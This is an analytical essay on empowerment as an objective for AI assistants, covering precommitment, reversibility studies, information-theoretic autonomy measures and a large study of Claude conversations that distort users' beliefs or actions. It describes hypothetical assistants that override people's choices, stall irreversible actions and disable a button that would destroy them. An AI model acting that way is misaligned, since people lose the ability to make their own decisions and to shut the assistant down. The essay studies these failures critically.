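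Joseph Raz gave a different answer in *The Morality of Freedom*. Before the student chooses, she may have no more reason to pursue nursing than carpentry. Once she has made nursing her goal, how well her life goes depends partly on how well she does as a nurse. She acquires reasons that her friends don't have, just as people acquire new reasons to help each other when they become friends. Raz thought people partly create their own lives in this way. The seven careers she turned down no longer have the same worth to her, and, as in the example for Kreps's formula, keeping them available adds value only if she might come to want them. But they contribute the same amount to her empowerment before and after she chooses.

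Adopting a goal may seem too easy a way to create reasons. Deciding to count blades of grass doesn't give anyone a good reason to do it. Raz accepted this and held that adopting a goal makes it more important only if it was already worth pursuing. Bratman also denied that merely intending to do something is a reason to do it, since people could then justify any foolish plan by forming it. If choosing never creates reasons, an assistant should still respect the student's choice because it is good evidence of what she wants and she has built other plans on it. But the choice would matter less, and new evidence could outweigh it more easily.

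### Decisions that people want to be final

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of *precommitment* in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Precommitment means deliberately removing one's own later options to keep to a present decision. Elster saw it as a way for people who know they are not fully rational to achieve indirectly what a fully rational person could achieve directly.

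The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern examples, including a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anesthesia during labor even if she begs for it. Doctors and lawyers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an agreement in which a patient, while well, authorizes treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might ask in advance to go to hospital at the first signs of mania. If autonomy includes making decisions about one's whole life, a person who signs such a contract is exercising it, and the doctor who follows it is carrying out their decision.

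Suppose Ulysses could sail to any of 32 harbors once his ship has passed the Sirens. If he stays tied until then, his empowerment over the whole voyage is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If the crew unties him, he could still sail to any of 32 harbors or jump overboard and die, which gives log₂ 33 = 5.04 bits. An assistant maximizing this figure would untie him, even though he is almost certain to jump.

An assistant that predicts Ulysses's behavior and adds up his empowerment over time would keep him tied to the mast, because his empowerment would be zero once he died. It would do this to protect his later options rather than to follow his order, so it would have tied him up even if he had never given one. It would also release him from any promise that permanently reduced his options.

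Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. In middle age, he begs her to revoke it. An assistant maximizing his empowerment would side with the middle-aged man, because he would have more options if he kept the land.

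That may even be the right answer, because precommitment may let an earlier self bind a later one unjustly. The middle-aged man might have learned that the gift would ruin the peasants, or he might be greedier than he was. Parfit thought that the man's wife could regard the young man she married as the one to whom she made the promise, almost as if he and the middle-aged man were different people. If they are, the young man was giving away someone else's property. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up altogether. Most legal systems also let people leave a marriage, a job or a monastery, even if they once promised to stay.

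These considerations give an assistant some reason to favor the later self, and to favor it more when the earlier decision gives up more. But most people also want to know whether the earlier self was thinking clearly, what has changed since, and whether the person foresaw this change and asked others to ignore it. A person's empowerment doesn't depend on any of these facts, even though they can differ from case to case. For example, the woman in labor foresaw that she would ask for anesthesia, while the nobleman foresaw greed but perhaps not new evidence.

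### Children, protesters and suicide

According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment is that it can conflict with goals that limit a person's capacity to pursue others. The paper gives the example of having a child, which leaves parents with far fewer choices about where to go on vacation. The paper does not propose a solution.

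In the example, the family hasn't had the child yet, but the conflict continues after the birth. An assistant managing the family's calendar would gain by sending the child to the grandparents every summer. The paper's introduction compares a good assistant to a good parent, who empowers a child to make important decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. The comparison works well for children because they have made few lasting decisions, but less well for the parents, who have already made some.

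Stephen Zhao made a more general version of this point in the comments under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He thought the submarine trip and suicide raised the same problem: people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if this reduces their empowerment. He added the example of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

Cannell's reply about the submarine, that the tourists exchange one kind of empowerment for another, doesn't cover the protester, who gives up freedom of movement for influence over the forest. Suppose she could either stand in any of eight places while loggers felled the tree, or tie herself to it and save it. She has nine possible outcomes, or 3.17 bits. Once she has tied herself up and can't undo the knots, she has 0 bits. The option of saving the tree raised her score only until she took it. An assistant that cut the rope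 would restore the 3.17 bits, but the tree would be lost. She also needs to be unable to leave, because otherwise the loggers could wait until she got bored. Schelling had similarly argued that people can gain an advantage in bargaining by giving up their ability to back down.

Zhao considered giving an assistant two modes, one to empower people and one to infer their goals and help with them. A higher-level part of the system would detect when someone intended to commit to a course of action and switch modes. He thought this would bring back many of the problems empowerment was supposed to avoid, since the assistant would again have to work out what people want. It would also have to distinguish a commitment from a passing wish. Still, people often announce their commitments, and an assistant that can converse could ask about the rest.

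Cannell argued that any AI fully aligned with people's interests would prevent suicide, so empowerment gives the right result. He imagined a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a tumor in his brain. Before the tumor, Bob would have wanted protection from this, and Cannell held that Bob's earlier desire to live outweighs his later desire to die. Cannell added that most people are not suicidal and don't want others to be.

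This is a persuasive argument for helping people in a crisis. Suicidal crises often pass, and illness can make people want things that they would reject when well. But Cannell's argument relies on what Bob wanted before and what changed his mind. As in a Ulysses contract, the earlier self takes priority over the later one. Empowerment doesn't depend on a person's history, so an assistant maximizing it would try to keep someone alive even when that history supported respecting their choice. Suppose a lifelong Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, knowing that she may die without it. Many legal systems require doctors to respect a competent adult's refusal. Her empowerment would be zero after her death, so the assistant would favor the transfusion however long she had held her beliefs.

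Cannell conceded that the empowerment of individuals is incomplete as an objective, but he still expected some broader definition of empowerment to be safe. Earlier, when discussing the person who wanted to give up all empowerment after 500 years, he suggested that the AI's wishes might no longer matter once it had made that person powerful enough. The commenter who had raised the example replied that it is a failure if people have to overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they might validly want. The commenter added that the same problem arises for anyone who wants to reduce their empowerment only slightly.

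### Asking once, then obeying

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham analyze more directly how an assistant should respond to a decision. They consider a person who wants an assistant to do either A or B. At each step, the person has a fixed probability of making a mistake, such as naming the wrong action or failing to confirm the right one. Before the person gives an order, the assistant commits to how many times it will ask for confirmation. If the person confirms every time, the assistant acts. Otherwise they start again.

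The table uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step and a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces value by 1% for each step of delay. The last column assumes that ζ, the setting that rewards reliability, is 2.

| Confirmations requested | Right action in the end | Attainability of each goal, allowing for delay | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
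| 1 | 98.8% | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

The assistant does best by asking once. A second question would prevent a few more errors, but it would take time and give the person another chance to fail to confirm a correct order. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant maximizing empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

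After the confirmation, the assistant obeys. If it never did, the person couldn't attain either goal, and their power would be lower than with any number of questions in the table. But this reason for obeying applies before the order, when both goals are still possible. Once the assistant has done A, the person has attained one goal and lost the other, so their power is 0 bits, down from 0.89 while they were choosing. Heitzig and Potham note that delaying an irreversible action lets the person keep the power to decide for longer. Their result avoids this reason to delay because the assistant commits in advance to acting after the last confirmation and considers only the person's power just before they choose. An assistant that looked further ahead and had made no commitment would have some reason to stall.

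This procedure guards against mistakes but does little to honor choices. The number of questions depends on how often the person slips and how harmful delay is. Under the formula, the assistant would obey immediately if the person made mistakes 1% of the time, ask once at 10% and ask twice at 30%. At 50% it would again obey immediately, because a confirmation from someone who answers at random carries no information. The formula includes neither the importance of the decision nor the thought behind it. Someone who has considered a career for years gets the same question as someone who picked it that morning, if both are equally likely to press the wrong button. Asking before an irreversible act is still good practice, and an objective that leads an assistant to ask is clearly better than one that gives it no reason to.

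### An assistant that binds itself

Heitzig and Potham's assistant also makes binding commitments about its behavior, because people plan better when they know how it will react. Suppose a person has two buttons and wants to get into either the library or the kitchen. The assistant will open the library if they press the left button and the kitchen if they press the right one, but they don't know this and have to guess. They can then reach each goal half the time, which gives log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit when ζ is 2. If the assistant commits to these responses and tells the person, they can reach each goal with certainty, which gives 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham also suggest that an assistant with only a few buttons to offer could group the person's possible goals and label each button with the policy that best serves one group.

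A commitment of this kind might protect the nursing student. If the assistant were going to cancel every enrollment, she could never complete a program, and her empowerment over a long enough horizon would be 0 bits even before she chose. A promise never to cancel would raise it to 3 bits. But the assistant would have to bind itself to that promise before she chose, because once she has enrolled, keeping it adds nothing to her empowerment, while canceling once and then promising to leave her next choice alone would add 3 bits.

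Heitzig and Potham's theorem doesn't show that the assistant would make this particular promise. They prove that, if the person is perfectly rational and the assistant always takes its best action, the assistant does at least as well by committing to a policy as by leaving its behavior open. It commits to the policy it would have followed anyway. If that policy includes canceling enrollments, the assistant would announce this and then do it. Its commitments make it predictable, which helps people plan, but they don't require it to respect what people have decided.

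The same limit appears when someone decides to do without the assistant. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simulations, a person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It leaves the pause button enabled if the person has less than about a one in eleven chance of pressing it at each opportunity. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it, so a person who wants to dismiss the assistant for good usually can't.

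### Are people happier with decisions they can reverse?

Some psychological evidence suggests that people are not always better off being able to change their minds, so an assistant that kept every decision open might not even do them good. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught a photography course to Harvard students, each of whom made two prints and gave one away. Some students had several days to swap the print they had kept for the other one, while the rest had to make a final choice. About two days later, students with a final choice had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other, than students who could still swap. A difference remained at the follow-up after the chance to swap had expired, although it was only marginally significant. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected no difference.

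The students knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those whose choice was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which 60 people ranked nine art posters and chose between the ones they had ranked third and fourth. They learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster had moved it up their rankings by an average of 0.71 places, while those who could exchange it hardly moved it. When the researchers described the experiment to 89 other students, 66.3% said they would prefer the version that allowed exchanges.

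The experiments were small, with only 25 people's actual feelings about their prints in the first analysis and 29 people's feelings about their posters in the second, but later researchers have found the same pattern. In *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (2022), Li, Ye and colleagues had 130 students of human resource management in Shanghai choose one of three job candidates. Those who could revise their decision became less satisfied with it, although only three of them changed it. They also spent more time imagining how a different choice might have turned out. *Keeping one's options open* reports that people with reversible decisions felt more regret and had less working memory available, apparently because the decision was still on their minds. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three more studies, in which final decisions changed which features of the options came to mind.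 The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) describes the evidence for lower satisfaction and greater regret as unequivocal.

The effect may not apply to every kind of decision. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found that being able to reverse a decision lowers satisfaction when people choose on the basis of quality, which they distinguish from choosing on the basis of taste. Gilbert and Ebert warn that reversibility can be well worth having when people know little about what they are choosing and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a home, a job or a marriage partner. An assistant's behavior would also matter most for these decisions, but nobody has tested the effect in marriage by assigning some couples the option to divorce and withholding it from others.

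Being able to swap prints made the students less content, even though almost none of them changed their minds. This supports Dworkin's argument that an option can change a person's situation even if they turn it down, and it counts against assuming that an unused option is harmless. Empowerment would be 1 bit for the students who could swap and 0 for the others, so the less satisfied group would score higher.

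But the experiments measured satisfaction, not autonomy, and they don't show that people are happier because others have honored their choices. Gilbert and Ebert attribute the effect to people's tendency to make the best of what they cannot change, and they note that voters come to see strengths in candidates they opposed once those candidates win. The classmate whom an official assigned to nursing might also grow to like it. An assistant that used these findings to justify making people's decisions final would also be overriding their wishes, since two-thirds of the students wanted to be able to change their minds. It could instead ask people whether they want a particular decision to be final, and do as they say.

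## Whether the score can tell a person's own decisions from decisions made for them

Effective empowerment is computed from what a person actually tends to do, and the score depends on how predictable that behavior is. People can be predictable because they have made up their minds or because someone else has decided for them, so the score may not let an assistant respond differently to people who decide for themselves and people who do as they are told. This limits how well effective empowerment answers the objection that the formula leaves out the person's will.

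### Certainty scores zero

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write the information between a person's next action A and a later state S as

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A),

where every term takes the present situation as given. Entropy is never negative, so effective empowerment for a single step cannot exceed the entropy of the person's next action.

Suppose the religious order writes to the lawyer and asks for a yes or a no. After years of thought she is certain to say yes, so the entropy of her answer is 0 and so is her effective empowerment. If there were a 1% chance that she would say no, her effective empowerment could be at most 0.08 bits. Another applicant can't be bothered to think about it and tosses a coin. If the order admits everyone who says yes, this applicant has an effective empowerment of 1 bit.

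The man who obeys his spiritual adviser also scores 0 once the situation includes the adviser's instruction, because his next action is then certain. Someone who makes a yes-or-no decision by flipping a fair coin gets the highest possible score for it.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

A defender can reply that the probabilities can describe what an observer doesn't know, so nothing in the person has to be random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat goals this way when they define goal revelation. Their probabilities represent the uncertainty of whoever is trying to infer the goal, such as a designer who can't tell which goal a particular user has. The lawyer is certain of her answer, but an assistant that has just met her may think yes and no equally likely, in which case her answer carries 1 bit.

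This reply also covers the applicant who tosses a coin. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the information flowing from people's actions to later events has two parts, one that their goals explain and one, called "goal-blind influence", that their goals don't. Goal-blind influence is zero for people who pursue each goal in a fixed way, but it is the whole 1 bit for the applicant with the coin. An observer who counted only the part that goals explain would give the lawyer 1 bit and the applicant with the coin 0.

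The lawyer's score now depends on how well the observer knows her. As the assistant learns about her plans, her score falls from 1 bit to 0, although nothing about her has changed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the probabilities before the interaction begins. The score then measures how well an interface lets people with different goals pursue them, which is useful for testing the interface but reveals little about any one user.

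The reply also doesn't address where goals come from. Suppose an adviser tells half of his followers to join the order and the other half to keep their jobs, and each follower adopts the instruction as a goal and never wavers. An observer who doesn't know who received which instruction learns 1 bit from each follower's answer, the same amount as from people who made up their own minds.

### An assistant that writes the predictable part

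*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* turns the entropy bound into a training rule for coding assistants. It uses 4,138 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, each with one attempted solution. For each solution, the method picks a random starting point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It finds the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold, then trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop. The programmer is supposed to take over where the code becomes hard to predict, because a real decision is likely there.

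The language model that estimates these probabilities is given the code so far but not the problem the code is meant to solve. If it were also given the problem, it could probably predict more of the solution, and the rule would have the assistant write more of the program even though the programmer's intentions were the same.

In the simulated tests, another language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems. At each turn it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then added up to ten tokens (short pieces of text) of its own. It solved more problems with this assistant than with any alternative, including untrained models and models trained to copy a fixed or random amount of text. The assistant also scored higher on a measure that gives less credit for a correct program the more the programmer had to read and write. The model that played the programmer had also written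 the solutions in the training data, so the assistant had learned from that model's habits. However, the assistant also did better than the alternatives on both measures when a different model played the programmer.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with the new method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

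| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance. The differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant.

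This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner, but weaker evidence that empowerment explains the preference, because any method that produced fewer and shorter suggestions might have pleased them. The threshold was also much looser in the study with people, where a stretch needed a probability of only about 6%, compared with about 80% in the simulations. A stretch containing three even yes-or-no choices has a probability of 12.5% if the rest is certain. That is above the 6% threshold, so the assistant could learn to make all three choices for the programmer.

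### Do people want to make the unpredictable decisions?

The training rule assumes that people care most about the decisions that are hardest to predict. In code, this is often roughly right. Programmers rarely mind if an assistant closes a bracket, and most want to choose the algorithm themselves. But a variable's name is also hard to predict, and few people care about it.

Outside coding, people's most predictable decisions can be the ones they least want to hand over. Someone who has voted for the same party for 40 years will almost certainly do so again, but would still object if software cast the vote. The lawyer's yes is equally predictable, but she commits herself to the order by saying it. She might also change her mind at the last moment, which she can do only if the decision is still hers.

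In a code editor, a good prediction does little harm because the programmer sees the suggestion and can reject it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* goes further and proposes assistants that identify when a person would predictably take an action, then take it for them. That would suit someone who renews the same train ticket every month. But if the action were a vote or a vow, the assistant would be making the decision, even if it always chose what the person would have chosen.

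### Measuring where a decision came from

A more direct approach is to measure how much of a decision comes from the person and how much from their surroundings. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Autonomy* (2008), which applies to any system that one can separate from its environment. Their first measure is

I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ | E),

where Xₜ is the system's internal state now, Xₜ₊₁ is its next internal state, and E is the history of its environment. It is the amount that the present internal state adds to a prediction of the next one, for someone who already knows everything that has happened around the system. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) divides the idea into two components. The environment must not determine what the system does next ("non-heteronomy"), and the system itself must ("self-determination"). A coin toss passes the first test but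 fails the second.

Suppose a man wakes each morning with a plan to spend the day in town or in the country, and then his adviser instructs him to do one or the other. The plan and the instruction are independent, and each is equally likely to be town or country. The table shows the scores, in bits, for four ways he might decide. Effective empowerment appears twice, for an observer who knows neither the plan nor the instruction and for one who knows both.

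| How he decides | Effective empowerment, observer knows neither | Effective empowerment, observer knows both | Autonomy, given the instruction | Autonomy, ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows his plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys the instruction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows his plan if told "town", reverses it if told "country" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

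Neither version of effective empowerment distinguishes the man who follows his own plan from the man who obeys orders. Both autonomy measures do, and both score the coin-toss case 0.

The last column shows the second measure, which Bertschinger and colleagues recommend for a system that fully controls its environment. If the man sets a reminder on his phone each morning and follows it, the reminder predicts his decision perfectly and his plan adds no further information. The first measure would then give him 0 bits for carrying out his own plan, while the second would give him 1. But in most relationships influence runs both ways. The man may hint at the advice he wants, and the adviser may then give it. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure that can separate the two directions of influence if we know how the system and its environment interact. It still can't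 divide credit between the plan and the instruction in cases like the bottom row, where the outcome depends on the two in combination. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives this pattern as the standard example of a next state that can't be predicted from the system or the environment alone.

The measure doesn't fully solve the problem of the settled person. If the man has planned to be in the country every day for ten years, his plan has no entropy and his autonomy score is 0, whether or not anyone else influences him. The measure also gives higher scores for persistence. Bertschinger (2009), in a summary also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and people remember what others have drilled into them. If the record of the man's environment began last month, a conviction the adviser instilled years ago would count as his own. If the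 record went back far enough to include the adviser's influence, the conviction would be attributed to his environment, but so would everything he learned from a good teacher. Christman's account of autonomy also considers history, but its test is whether the person would have resisted the influence.

Measuring any of this in a person would require a record of their internal states and of everything that might have influenced them. Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measures on simple automata, including moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* extends the calculations to artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Researchers can read these agents' internal states directly, which they cannot do with the lawyer.

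### Skills and values that change with use

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine the source of people's decisions without using a formula. They divide autonomy within one area of skill, such as diagnosing patients, into skilled competence and authentic value formation. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in that area, and authentic value formation is the ability to form one's own values and preferences about it.

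A doctor who has relied on an AI system for years can still write any diagnosis, so her empowerment stays the same however much skill she loses. Her goal-attainment power might rise, because she reaches more correct diagnoses with the system's help. The loss would show up in that measure only if someone calculated it for her working without the system. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which students gave good feedback on each other's work while an AI tool prompted them, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts stopped. They add that this may show dependence on the tool rather than a loss of skill, since the study didn't cover long-term use.

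They don't think every lost skill matters. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, which is rarely a problem. But they note that people don't learn to program nearly as well when a language model writes the first draft. Beginners may need to practice writing the code that a language model can easily predict. If an assistant writes that code for them, they could be left with only the decisions they aren't yet able to make.

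Buijsman and colleagues propose that autonomy requires people at least to be able to notice when their values have shifted, because otherwise they can't judge whether the change fits their deeper commitments. They describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. Participants tended to write posts that matched the assistant's bias and to express similar opinions when asked afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. All of them could have rejected every suggestion, so a measure of their options would have shown no loss.

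Evidence that such shifts last is much weaker. Buijsman and colleagues present the gradual build-up of inauthentic values as a hypothesis. In another study they cite, people who had used a biased AI system to classify medical images kept making the system's mistakes when they worked without it, but the researchers tested them on only one further task.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning people when a case is unlike the system's training data, having them practice regularly without the AI, and adding "positive friction", meaning deliberate interruptions that prompt people to reflect. Such interruptions conflict with the approach in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which avoids asking users questions because they could break users' concentration. Both may be right, since a patient choosing a treatment may have more reason to be interrupted than a programmer finishing a loop. Buijsman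 and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet on whether the warnings or the interruptions work.

With their account, researchers could detect a loss of skill or a borrowed opinion that empowerment misses, but the research would be slow. They would have to test participants without the AI before and after a period of using it, compare them with people who hadn't used it, and find out what the participants valued at the start. The results for radiologists might not apply to teachers.

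### Rating real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant's influence on a much larger scale. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This has little to do with empowerment measured in bits. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense, although he has very few options.

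Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the study mostly measures whether a conversation could distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. For actions, the rating is "none" if the assistant helps someone clarify their goals, "mild" if the person asks for direction on something minor, such as whether to send a message now, and "severe" if they hand over many decisions in different parts of their life.

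The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale because it treats a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreeing. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the approximate rates.

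| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The coding study therefore tested its assistant where this risk is low. Personal conversations often involved complete scripts, with people asking what to say to a partner or relative and appearing to send the answer word for word.

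The researchers also found signs that distortion had actually occurred, affecting actions in 0.018% of conversations and beliefs in 0.048%. Some people regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the assistant.

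A separate analysis covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that distortion had actually occurred, the share was below average if people had judged or acted against their own values, but above average if they had come to believe something false. The users who give ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, the finding makes it risky to treat enjoyment as evidence of autonomy, including in the case of the 14 programmers who preferred the trained assistant.

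Ratings like these can also influence training, because developers use them to build preference models, which score an assistant's possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

This approach can separate cases that get the same score from every measure of options. If the lawyer asks an assistant to help her think through her reasons for joining the order, the conversation has no potential for distortion. If she asks for a verdict and obeys it, the potential may be severe, even though she has the same options afterwards in both cases. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as disempowering in itself, so her later obedience to the head of the order wouldn't count as disempowerment if it fitted her values.

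These ratings require access to private conversations and a rater that must judge what is true and whose values a decision reflects. In this study, the rater came from the same family of models as the assistant, and two of the four authors worked for the company that makes both. Each rating also covers only one conversation, and only what the assistant might have done to the person. So if the novice who grew up in a sect asked Claude only for the times of trains to the convent, her conversation would be rated "none".
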